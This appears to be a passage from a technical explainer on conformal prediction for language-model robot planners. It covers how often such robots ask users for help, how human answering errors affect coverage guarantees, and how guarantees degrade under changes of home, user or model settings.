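The instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd))

where p_red_box means that the robot picks up the red box and pd that it puts down what it carries. The second "eventually" sits inside the first, so the box has to be picked up before it can be delivered. Existing planners can turn such a formula into a route and a sequence of actions that provably satisfy it. The remaining risk is that the formula doesn't match what the user said. In one mistake the researchers describe, a misplaced parenthesis changed when the robot had to stay at a monument.

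The translator builds the formula in steps, adding one symbol or proposition at a time. At each step, it samples the primary model, GPT-4o, ten times and forms a prediction set from the answer frequencies. If the set holds one answer, the translator adds it to the formula. If it holds several, the translator puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers in both models' prediction sets. If one answer remains, the translator adds it to the formula, and if several remain, it asks the user to choose. If no answers remain, or the right answer is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

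For example, suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and the next piece is either the red box or the green bottle. GPT-4o gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so both are in its set. DeepSeek gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so only the red box is in both sets, and the program continues without asking the user.

Calibration has to allow for both models. The nonconformity score of a whole formula is

r = 1 − min F(right answer)

where F is the frequency of the right answer and the minimum runs over every step and both models. If the new formula's score is within the threshold, the right answer is in both sets at every step, and so it is also in their intersection. The usual conformal argument then gives the chosen success rate, provided the user always picks the right answer when it is on the list. The price is a lower cutoff, since one weak answer from either model drags the score down. The second model saves questions only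 if it removes more wrong options than the lower cutoff lets in.

### What the second model saves

It did so in experiments by Sundarsingh and colleagues, who wrote 1,000 delivery and transport instructions. In each of ten rounds, they used 200 for calibration and 20 for testing, and ran the translator with and without the second model on the same data.

| Target | Second model | Correct formulas | Steps with a question to the user | Formulas with a question to the user |
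|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | No | 95.3% | 3.4% | 30% |
| 97% | Yes | 96.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 97% | No | 97.0% | 4.0% | 36% |
| 99% | Yes | 99.2% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 99% | No | 98.2% | 7.4% | 36.5% |

At a target of 99%, the second model cut the share of formulas with a question from 36.5% to 4%. Each row covers only 200 test formulas, so 4% is about eight formulas and the exact rates are uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Without the second model, raising the target from 97% to 99% nearly doubled the step rate but barely changed the share of formulas with a question, because almost all the extra questions were in formulas that already had one.

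The result for 95% is the most useful to someone who wants an independent robot, because the translator never asked the user and still got 94.4% of the formulas right. On a separate sample of 182 instructions, a version that always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer got 87.4% right. Both models are much less capable than those of 2026, so current ones might need even less help, or make the second model unnecessary.

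A second model can correct a slip such as a strange proposition, but it has no more information about the user's intentions than the first. If both models assume that "the drawer" means the top one, their agreement hides the ambiguity. The test set offers few chances to observe this because, when an instruction allowed two readings, the researchers counted only the one they had in mind as correct. The second model also doesn't catch every confident mistake, because the program doesn't consult it when GPT-4o's set contains only one answer, even if that answer is wrong.

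The two methods can't be ranked by how often the robot asks for help per step, because a step in *CoFineLLM* is a move on a grid, while a step in *ConformalNL2LTL* adds a symbol to a formula. The planners also differ enormously in size. Only the comparisons within each study show how much a method reduces those requests.

### Better scores and other sources of information

An engineer can also keep the planner and learn a better nonconformity score. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to compute the score from features of the situation, then calibrate the score in the usual way. For a robot that plans a route, the network sets a safety margin around obstacles, wide in a doorway and narrow in an open hall. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 91.5%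 of trials, with paths 4.5% longer than an incautious planner's. With a fixed conformal margin, it reached its goal in 87.8% of trials, with paths 12.2% longer.

This robot never asks for help, so the experiment has no help rate. The closest evidence to a planner choosing among options comes from image classification, where the learned scores made prediction sets 4.7 to 9.9% smaller. Smaller sets might not lead to fewer questions, as in KnowNo's kitchen test.

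Calibrating on task results instead of single steps may reduce requests for help further. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting an expert by running whole tasks and recording whether they succeed. A doubtful movement need not count as a failure if the robot can recover from it, whereas KnowNo's score for a whole task depends on the task's worst step.

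Some questions are unnecessary because the robot can get the answer from its own sensors. Pathak and Krishna simulated grasps that failed because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or the surface too slippery. The best image classifier identified the cause in 55% of episodes, while a simple classifier that used force and gripper readings identified it in 99%. When the six vision-language models received these readings as ten lines of text, four of them identified the cause in 46 to 54% of episodes, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common cause. This accuracy is still poor, but the penalty for reading the sensors was only half that for a retry. When the penalty for a question was at least six times that for a retry, consulting the sensors was the best choice for four of the six models.

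## Whether the person who is asked answers correctly

Asking fewer questions helps only if people answer them correctly. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option if the list contains it and otherwise halts the robot. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation and leave human error to future work.

The premise that the user answers correctly is easy to accept when they know which of two bowls they meant, but harder when they are on the phone, misread the question, or don't know that the grey bowl is metal.

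### What wrong answers cost

Let h be the share of scenarios in which the robot asks, and w the chance that the answer is wrong when it does. A scenario can now fail in two ways. The set omits the right option in at most a share ε of scenarios, and the person answers wrongly in a share h × w. Together,

failure rate ≤ ε + h × w

In the kitchen trials, ε was 0.15 and the robot asked in 67% of scenarios. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the failure rate would rise by 0.67 × 0.05, or about 3.4 percentage points, and the guaranteed success rate would fall from 85% to about 81.7%.

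A stricter error level can compensate for wrong answers. With ε = 0.10, the guarantee is at least 85% again, because wrong answers lower it by at most five percentage points, even if the robot always asks. But if the robot asks nearly every time and a fifth of the answers are wrong, no error level can guarantee 85%.

Stricter levels can also lower the success rate, since they make the robot ask in scenarios where it would have acted alone. This happens if, for example, the robot would have been right in 97% of those scenarios and the person is right in 95%.

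In a task of several steps, each question is another chance for a wrong answer. If w is the share of all questions that people answer wrongly, then

failure rate ≤ ε + w × average number of questions per task

The robot that sorted toy food asked for help in 58% of its steps, or about 1.7 times per three-step task. If 5% of the answers were wrong, its guarantee would fall from 75% to about 66%. At the same error rate, a robot that asked ten questions per task could lose up to 50 percentage points. About 40% of such tasks would contain at least one wrong answer if the errors were independent, and fewer would if most of the errors came from a few confused users. The 50-point bound holds in either case, but it is calculated as if every wrong answer made the task fail, and a robot can sometimes correct a mistake, for example by moving a misplaced doughnut.

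### Questions about wishes and questions about facts

Whether 5% is realistic depends partly on what the robot asks about. In the theoretical paper *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish decisions where the person has information that the model lacks from those where the person has no extra information. They cite a long line of studies in which statistical models did better on average than people.

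Asking works best when the question is about the user's wishes, because only the user knows which drawer they meant. If the question is whether a bowl is safe in the microwave, the user may know the answer, or may have only the same view of the bowl as the camera. A robot using KnowNo asks in both cases, because a low score doesn't show why the model is uncertain.

The best-controlled experiments on people and prediction sets use questions of fact, such as what a blurred photograph shows, so their error rates are probably too high for a user who is asked "plastic or metal?" and already knows which they want. Those rates are more relevant when the robot needs a fact that the person may not know either.

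### Do prediction sets help people?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with three tasks. People recognised objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in online comments, or sorted names from Wikipedia into types such as "politician" and "sports team". Some received no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list. The main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of task and help.

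The table gives effect sizes for accuracy as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top three against no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal set against top three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

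For objects, the difference between the top three and no help was not statistically significant, but all the other differences were. Conformal sets clearly improved accuracy, but they did not consistently save time. Average response times for objects and names were lowest with conformal sets, but the difference was statistically significant only for names.

Much of this benefit may not carry over to robots. The conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, and a robot with a single option acts without asking. It asks a person only when the set contains several options, and participants were less accurate with those larger sets.

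In the emotion task, the prediction sets contained the right label about 92% of the time, but participants chose it only 59% of the time. They were therefore wrong in at least about 36% of the cases where the set contained the right label. This is an extreme case, because the emotion in a short comment is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, the model's own first choice was right 67% of the time. On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who could see its prediction sets, so handing the decision to a person would have lowered accuracy.

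### Long lists

Longer lists make it harder to find the right answer. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. On difficult but undistorted photographs, people shown conformal sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged about 51. The photographs with longer sets were also harder for the model, so list length may not explain the whole difference. But when people with conformal sets answered incorrectly, the right label was on the list 60% of the time.

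A planner like KnowNo offers at most five options, so its users don't have to search through 51, but irrelevant options still give them more ways to answer wrongly. Liang and colleagues therefore propose two measures of the option set. The exact set rate is how often the set contains all the valid actions and nothing else. The non-compliant contamination rate is the share of sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction. A set that includes an apple when the user asked for a soda counts against the planner on both measures.

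### When the right option is missing

Suppose the user wants the ceramic bowl, but the robot asks, "Steel or plastic?" Under KnowNo's assumption, the user then halts the robot, but a real user may settle for plastic. This doesn't change the bound on failures, because the scenario already counted as a failure when the set left out the right option. But the robot now takes a wrong action instead of stopping, and if the user settles for steel, that action is also dangerous.

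Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this temptation in their experiment. They distorted some photographs with blur, snow or frost, which made the model's top guesses unreliable. Participants could always ignore the suggestions and search all 1,000 labels. The table compares results for two groups of difficult, distorted photographs that differ in the size of their conformal sets.

| What people saw | Group with smaller sets: right label shown / people right | Group with larger sets: right label shown / people right |
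|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – / 24% | – / 52% |
| Top guess | 0% / 17% | 10% / 41% |
| Top ten guesses | 60% / 36% | 20% / 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% / 45% | 90% / 51% |

When the top ten guesses usually omitted the right label, people who saw them did 22 percentage points worse than people who saw nothing. The researchers suggest that people may have relied too much on the list. Each group contained only ten photographs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The conformal sets averaged about 91 labels in the second group and neither helped nor hurt people's performance there.

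Adding "something else" to every list, an obvious remedy, made people less accurate in an image-labelling study. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and give a different label. People were more accurate in the strict version at every competitive error level, even though it forces a mistake whenever a non-empty set lacks the right label.

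One likely reason is that the people were less accurate than the model. Without help they were right 76% of the time, against about 85% for the classifier, so when they chose an answer outside the list, they may often have passed over a correct one on it. A user who wants the ceramic bowl, by contrast, is a better judge of that than the model and needs a way to say so. The strict version therefore suits questions of fact better than questions about what the user wants.

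Even for questions of fact, restricting people to a list of answers can make them answer incorrectly when they would have been correct alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. Under certain assumptions about how people choose, they use conformal risk control to keep its frequency below a limit set by the user. In their tests on data from two human studies, systems that caused less of this harm also improved average accuracy less.

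### A list, a confirmation or an open question

When a robot offers a list, the person has to recognise the right answer. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways people use such a list. Some decide first and then check whether their answer is there, while others use the list to narrow down what they consider. If the ceramic bowl is missing from the list, someone who has already decided on it should notice, but someone choosing from the list may never think of it.

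Lists of this kind also don't show which option the model rates as more likely. It would be misleading for a robot to add its coverage rate, as in "I'm 85% sure it's one of these", because that rate is an average over many lists, not the probability that a particular list contains the answer. Hullman and colleagues point out that even applied research papers occasionally confuse the two. The screens in Cresswell and colleagues' trial encouraged this confusion by presenting the average coverage as the probability that the answer was on the list shown.

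A yes/no confirmation takes less effort, but it works only if the person is willing to say no. Let p be the chance that the robot's proposal is right, and let a be the chance that the person approves a wrong one. The robot then takes a wrong action in a share

(1 − p) × a

of the scenarios. With p = 0.90, an attentive user who approves 5% of wrong proposals reduces wrong actions from 10% to 0.5%. One who approves half of them reduces the figure only to 5%, and one who always says yes has no effect on it at all, though the robot interrupts them every time. Better planners may make such habits more likely. If 19 of 20 proposals are right, the user gets little practice in saying no.

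People don't accept every suggestion, at least when they are paid for right answers. Zhang and colleagues' participants correctly answered 56% of one group of difficult, undistorted photographs, although the single suggestion they saw was right for only 40%. But on the first group of distorted photographs, where the suggestion was always wrong, their accuracy was about seven percentage points lower than that of people who saw no suggestion.

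An open question, such as "Which bowl do you mean?", doesn't present a plausible wrong option that the user might accept, but the robot has to interpret the reply. "The white one" may fit both the plastic and the ceramic bowl, and a language model that turns the reply into an action can misinterpret it, just as it can misinterpret the original instruction. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover this step. The robot could treat the reply as a new instruction and build another prediction set, but that set could also omit the correct action, which would add to the failure rate.

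When a robot asks what the user wants, a short list followed by "or something else?" seems a sensible compromise. The user can answer in one word if the list includes what they want, and can name something else if it doesn't. When a robot asks for confirmation of a single action with serious consequences, the question is safer if it includes the reason for concern, since "Heat the metal bowl?" gives an inattentive user more to notice than "Shall I go on?"

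### What the robot experiments leave out

Most of the robot experiments in earlier sections don't test what happens when the person answers incorrectly. Ren and colleagues simulated the user in the food-sorting trials and assumed in all their experiments that the help was faithful. Liang and colleagues' success rates depend only on what the prediction set contains, not on anyone's answer. In the navigation tests, the simulated helper always knew the right way. Pathak and Krishna did include a fallible helper, but they chose the error rates themselves.

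These experiments measure how often a robot asks or how many options it offers. They count a question asked while the user is reading the same as one asked while the user is holding a hot pan, though the second interrupts more and may get a more careless answer. A help rate also can't show whether the user has stopped trusting the robot, or trusts it so much that they no longer read its questions.

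Participants in Zhang and colleagues' labelling study took about 20 minutes on average, slightly longer with a conformal set or the top ten guesses than with one suggestion or none. They also overvalued the help. People with conformal sets earned about $1 more than people without suggestions, but on average said they would pay $1.78 to have the sets again. People with the top ten guesses earned about $0.88 more and said they would pay $1.84. A robot's users might likewise say its questions are useful even when the questions do little to help it succeed.

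Both experiments took place in a single session, and participants earned more for right answers. Cresswell and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every response, and in the emotion task they included attention checks to catch people who answered without reading. A robot's user gets no such bonus and may face the same questions for months, so the results can't show whether people begin to approve out of habit after fifty similar questions.

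### Including human error in the calibration

A defender of the guarantee can reply that an engineer can allow for human error, most simply by measuring w. Suppose the engineer runs 400 scenarios, the robot asks in 268 of them, and people answer 13 questions wrongly, or just under 5%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 8%. Since the robot asks in 67% of scenarios, the engineer should allow a little over five percentage points for wrong answers and lower ε by at least that much. A lower ε changes the lists and adds questions, so the engineer then has to measure w again.

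The engineer can also treat the robot and the person as one system, fix the cutoff, run the system on new scenarios and count the failures, whatever their cause. If the system fails in 20 of 200 independent scenarios, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 15%. This test requires no assumption about why people make mistakes, but it covers only one cutoff and one way of asking.

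Choosing the cutoff on the same data is harder. Conformal risk control requires that failures never increase as the robot becomes more cautious. They can increase when the person is fallible, because a lower cutoff produces longer lists, from which the person may choose wrongly more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a search method for such cases. It assumes that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on any shorter list that still contains it. Each answer, right or wrong, therefore gives information about many cutoffs.

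The test of the method covered 1,080 answers and used a calibration set of 120 images. A household robot that faced ten scenarios a day would need 108 days to collect that many answers. The method looks for the cutoff with the highest average accuracy but does not guarantee that this accuracy reaches the user's target.

All these approaches need a reliable record of the right answer. Ren and colleagues imagine users telling the robot their true intentions while it collects calibration data. But if the same person supplies the label and the answer at the same moment, a misunderstanding will affect both and the engineer won't see it. A better procedure is to have users write down their goal beforehand, then answer the robot's question during the task, amid the usual distractions.

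Wrong labels also weaken the coverage guarantee. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct option at a rate of only 1 − ε − η, so 5% wrong labels can reduce coverage by another five percentage points. In practice the loss may be smaller, because the model often gives a wrong label a low score, which lowers the cutoff and makes the robot ask more.

A single labelling session can show how often an attentive person answers wrongly. The engineer would have to keep recording both goals and answers for three months to find out whether the same person still reads the questions by then.

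## Whether the guarantee survives a change of home, user or model

An engineer calibrates a robot once, and the robot then works for months or years. In that time the household may buy new bowls, a guest may start giving the orders, or the company that hosts the language model may replace it. The coverage proof assumes that the calibration scenarios and the new ones are exchangeable. One way to check this is to shuffle the two sets together and see whether anyone can pick out the new scenarios more accurately than by chance. If someone can, the scenarios are not exchangeable.

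### What can change

A scenario has inputs (the scene and the instruction) and a right option, which depends on what the user wants. The model turns the inputs into scores. The inputs, the right option and the model can each change while the other two stay the same.

| Change | Mix of inputs | Right option for the same inputs | Scores for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects in the home | Changes | Same | Same |
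| More ambiguous instructions | Changes | Same | Same |
| A user who means something else by the same words | Same | Changes | Same |
| An updated or compressed model | Same | Same | Change |
| A policy retrained on its own corrections | Same | May change | Change |

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. When the right answer for the same inputs changes, they call it concept shift.

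Concept shift is harder to notice. Suppose 90% of the people who helped with calibration mean the top drawer when they say "the drawer", and the robot's prediction set for this instruction contains only the top drawer. If a new user always means the bottom drawer, coverage for this instruction falls from 90% to zero. The camera image, the words and the scores are all the same as before, so a program that checks for unfamiliar inputs would not detect the change.

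In one instruction that Sundarsingh and colleagues translated into a logical formula, the robot must stay out of a region until it reaches a certain street, "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. These could be two separate requirements, or the robot may have to reach the street before it starts the delivery. The researchers counted the first reading as correct. They point out that the person who labels the calibration data may read such sentences differently from the person who later uses the robot, and that this distribution shift may lower the success rate.

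Retraining a policy can change both the scores and the right answer. In the steering system by Yuan and colleagues, the right option for a left-handed user is "none of the above" while the gripper always misses the left hole, but becomes "left hole" once training fixes this. The old threshold comes from scores for a set of options that the robot no longer produces.

The corrections are also a poor calibration set. The robot collects them only when it asks for help, so they over-represent scenarios in which it was uncertain and leave out those in which it was confidently wrong. If the engineer has also trained the policy on them, the policy will score better on those scenarios than on new ones. The engineer needs to calibrate on new scenarios that were not used in training.

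### How far coverage can fall

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Let P be the distribution of calibration scenarios and Q the distribution of scenarios in the new home. Once the engineer has fixed the threshold q, "the right option's nonconformity score is at most q" is an event like any other. Its probability can therefore differ between the two homes by no more than the distance:

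Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − TV(P, Q)

The left side is coverage in the new home. The first term on the right is coverage in the old one, which averages at least 1 − ε over possible calibration sets. This gives

coverage in the new home ≥ 1 − ε − TV(P, Q)

The bound is often far below actual coverage. Suppose 60% of the calibration instructions are clear and 40% are ambiguous, with coverage of 96% for the clear ones and 81% for the ambiguous ones, or 90% overall. In the new home, 80% of instructions are ambiguous, but each kind is otherwise unchanged. The distance between the two mixes is 0.4, so the bound guarantees only 50% coverage. Actual coverage is 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 81%, or 84%.

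The bound is even weaker for long tasks. If the distance is 0.05 at each step and the steps are independent, the distance between whole ten-step tasks can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

Engineers rarely know the distance. Scenarios consist of images and sentences, and two samples of 400 would share almost no scenes even if they came from the same kitchen. Comparing frequencies directly would therefore give a distance close to 1 whether or not the homes differed. Nonconformity scores are single numbers and much easier to compare, but to compute them for the new home, someone must mark the right option in each new scenario. With those labels, the engineer could simply recalibrate.

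Without labels, an engineer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If its accuracy is a on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 70% means a distance of at least 0.4. This can serve as an alarm, but it gives no upper limit on the distance, and a classifier trained only on inputs can't detect that a new user means the other drawer by the same words.

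### Unfamiliar tasks, unfamiliar objects

Tests under a deliberate shift gave seemingly contradictory results for two of the planners in earlier sections. ConformalNL2LTL, the translator by Sundarsingh and colleagues, fell far short of its target, while CoFineLLM, the fine-tuned planner by Wang and colleagues, stayed above its target.

The researchers calibrated the translator on delivery and transport instructions and tested it on three other kinds of task. In these, the robot exchanges messages with other agents ("Send sensor data as soon as you get confirmation from agent 4"), greets people and answers questions, or explores an area until its map is reliable. The translator's prompt included the new skills and naming rules, but the threshold still came from the delivery and transport instructions.

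Wang and colleagues changed much less. They kept the four types of mission, such as picking something up or putting one object next to another, but replaced the keys, balls, boxes and doors with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars.

| Planner | Target | Correct, familiar / shifted | Steps with a question, familiar / shifted | Tasks with a question, familiar / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConformalNL2LTL | 95% | 94.4% / 79.5% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 3.5% |
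| ConformalNL2LTL | 97% | 96.8% / 80.5% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 2.5% / 4% |
| ConformalNL2LTL | 99% | 99.2% / 84.5% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 4% / 6% |
| *CoFineLLM* | 95% | 98.7% / 98.1% | 9.7% / 6.0% | 50.2% / 28.3% |
| Same planner, cross-entropy only | 95% | 98.7% / 95.1% | 12.7% / 11.7% | 58.8% / 41.1% |

Each of the translator's success rates under shift comes from ten runs of 20 instructions, or 200 in all. That makes each rate uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which can't account for a 15-point drop. The drop also means that the total variation distance between the two kinds of task is probably at least 0.15, three times the 5% error level.

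The translator asked for help only slightly more often as its failures increased. At the 95% target, failures rose from about 6% of instructions to 20.5%, while the share of formulas for which it asked the user a question rose only from zero to 3.5%. Raising the target to 99% reduced failures to 15.5%, still more than 15 times the 1% that target permits. Some of these failures may not have been wrong formulas that the robot would have carried out, because a translation that stops early also counts as a failure. Sundarsingh and colleagues write that most errors came from steps where the right answer was missing from one or both models' prediction sets.

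Some of the failures may also come from doubtful labels. One example instruction tells the robot to "say hello", but its listed skills include only displaying a greeting and detecting a hello from a person. Whoever checks the formula has to decide which of the two the instruction means.

*CoFineLLM* had an easier test. The new grid had 15 cells instead of 36, so the robot probably needed fewer moves and had fewer chances to go wrong. The robot also asked less often than in the familiar grid, which suggests that the new tasks were easier for the planner, even though the objects were new. The planner could also lose some accuracy and still meet its 95% target, because it had produced correct plans in 98.7% of familiar tasks. The version trained with cross-entropy alone lost 3.6 percentage points and still met the target.

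Wang and colleagues used only 80 shifted scenarios, so their measured rate of 95.1% is compatible with a true rate several points below 95%. They present the test as part of their hardware experiments, and a small wheeled robot with an arm did carry out example plans in a miniature street scene. But the percentages measure only the planner's choices, not whether the robot completed the movements.

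The two studies therefore don't show that one method is more robust than the other. A planner that has learned to fetch a yellow ball can use nearly the same reasoning to fetch a red car, but translating "explore if the map uncertainty is not low" requires a condition that delivery instructions may never contain. The navigation tests by Feliren and colleagues fall between these two cases, since the robot had the same kind of task in unfamiliar buildings and coverage dropped below the target in most of them.

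### More ambiguous instructions

Liang and colleagues designed their tests to separate some of these changes. They calibrated their kitchen robot on 400 scenarios that mixed clear, ambiguous and unsafe instructions. The shifted tests used 200 unambiguous instructions, 200 ambiguous ones, and 100 entirely new scenes and instructions.

The first two sets change the proportions of familiar kinds of instruction, so coverage on each set is the coverage for that kind, which the overall average normally hides. In the invented example above, the same robot would have 96% coverage on a test with only clear instructions and 81% on a test with only ambiguous ones. The help rate also becomes easier to interpret, because every question about an unambiguous instruction is over-asking and every action the robot takes alone on an ambiguous one is a guess. The novel scenes are a different kind of test, because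 the calibration set may contain nothing like them.

Their safety-critical scenarios, described earlier, are another case of changed proportions. KnowNo's coverage on them was nearly the same as on the mixed scenarios, probably because the calibration set already included safety-related tasks.

### The same model with different settings

The scores can change even when the inputs and the user's wishes stay the same. Engineers often quantise a language model, storing its numbers with fewer bits, so that it fits on a robot's own computer. They may also change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices.

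The temperature T has a simple effect on the letter scores. A model that gives option i a probability of p_i at a temperature of 1 gives it

p_i^(1/T) ÷ Σ p_j^(1/T)

at temperature T. Suppose the planner gives 0.60 to heating the metal bowl, 0.30 to heating the plastic one, and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to the other options. The cutoff is 0.21, so both bowls are in the set and the robot asks. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, which gives 0.79 for the metal bowl and 0.20 for the plastic one. Only the metal bowl now passes the old cutoff, and the robot heats it without asking. The order of the options is the same as before.

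*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured such effects in eight small language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 12 test configurations combined three levels of quantisation with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The models answered multiple-choice and classification questions. The study used no robot, but KnowNo's planner also chooses among labelled options, and the study's main experiments used the same kind of nonconformity score as KnowNo.

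The table shows coverage for a target of 90%, averaged over the eight models. The deployed model always ran with 4-bit quantisation at a temperature of 0.5. "Worst" is the calibration configuration that gave each model its lowest coverage.

| Test | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
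| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The fourth test, MobileActions, comes from a dataset for choosing functions on a phone, so it is the closest of the four to a planner choosing among skills. Average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but under the worst calibration settings, six of the eight models had coverage below 90%.

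The calibration and test sets contained thousands of questions each, so chance explains little of these gaps. The effect depended heavily on the model. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. An engineer therefore can't assume that a change that was harmless for one planner will be harmless for the next. A change that raises coverage also has a drawback, because the robot probably asks more often.

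Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments don't quite establish their conclusion that temperature and quantisation can each cause the problem alone, because they fixed one setting in the deployed model but still varied both across the calibration configurations. The figures do suggest that temperature had the larger effect. On MMLU-Pro, averaging over all three quantisation levels in deployment left coverage almost unchanged, at 64.8%, while averaging over all four temperatures raised it to 84.2%.

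Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that their guarantee also requires keeping the number of samples per question and the threshold for merging similar answers the same after calibration. A planner that scores answers by their frequency in ten samples can't keep its old cutoff if it switches to five to save money.

### Calibrating again

The most reliable response to a new model is to calibrate again. The engineer can reuse the old scenarios, because the inputs and the users' goals haven't changed. But if the planner writes its own options, the new model will write different ones, and somebody has to mark the right option in each new list. This goes faster if the original records give the goal in words, such as "plastic bowl in the microwave", as well as the letter of the right option.

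An engineer who knows which configurations the robot might use can also calibrate a threshold for each and keep the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that coverage then reaches the target in every configuration on the list, even if the robot has no record of which one is running. In most configurations, the robot will ask more often than it would with the threshold calibrated for that configuration.

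They also tried to reduce this excess by estimating the current configuration from the sizes of the prediction sets that different thresholds would produce. The method must split its error level between this estimate and the answer, and it can be more cautious than the simple maximum. For Qwen2.5-3B on the five-option questions in CommonsenseQA, the method's sets averaged 4.96 options. A robot with such a planner would practically always ask, and show the user almost the full list.

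A new home or a new user requires new labelled scenarios. Labelling them is fairly quick, but a robot that receives ten instructions a day would need 40 days to collect 400. The methods below are meant to keep the old calibration set useful in the meantime.

### Giving some calibration scenarios more weight

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the engineer can give more weight to calibration scenarios that resemble the new home. The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common x is in the new home than in the calibration data:

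w(x) = Q(x) ÷ P(x)

The threshold is then the smallest calibration score q for which

(total weight of calibration scores ≤ q) ÷ (total weight of all calibration scores + weight of the new scenario) ≥ 1 − ε

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

This example reuses the 19 invented kitchen scores from the section on prediction sets, where ε was 0.1, the ordinary threshold was 0.79 and the cutoff was 0.21. In this version, five of the 19 scenarios had ambiguous instructions, including the one with the worst score, 0.93. The engineer knows that 25% of instructions were ambiguous where the calibration data came from and that 50% are ambiguous in the new home, so an ambiguous scenario gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2 and a clear one gets 0.50 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

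The total calibration weight is 5 × 2 + 14 × 0.67, or about 19.3. A new ambiguous instruction adds 2, bringing the total to 21.3. The 18 scores up to 0.79 have a combined weight of 17.3, which is only 81% of the total, so the threshold rises to 0.93 and the cutoff falls to 0.07. In KnowNo's example with the two bowls, putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin scored 0.08, so it now joins the two microwave options on the list.

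If the ratio is right, coverage in the new home is again at least 90%. But the engineer rarely knows the ratio. Two shares are easy to estimate, but kitchens differ in far more than their share of ambiguous instructions. A classifier that tells old scenes from new ones can approximate the ratio, though any error in the estimate weakens the guarantee.

Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, this gives about 14 scenarios instead of 19. With more extreme weights, a few scenarios can determine the threshold.

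Weighting cannot correct for every change. If the new home contains situations that never occur in the calibration data, P(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite. Reweighting the data cannot show how well the model handles those situations. Weighting also doesn't help with the new user and the bottom drawer. The inputs are as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change.

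### Adjusting the error level after each decision

Adaptive conformal inference needs no information about what has changed. It watches for misses and makes the robot more cautious after each one. Let err_t be 1 if the prediction set at decision t omits the right option, and 0 if it includes it. The robot uses an error level of ε_t for that decision and then updates it:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ × (ε − err_t)

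Here ε is the user's target and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss followed by a success looks like this.

| Decision | Error level used | Right option in the set? | Next error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | No | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | Yes | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.060 |

A miss lowers the error level by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes make up for one miss, which is the ratio the user asked for.

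The method limits the number of misses without any assumption about exchangeability. Adding up the updates over T decisions gives

number of misses = ε × T + (first error level − last error level) ÷ γ

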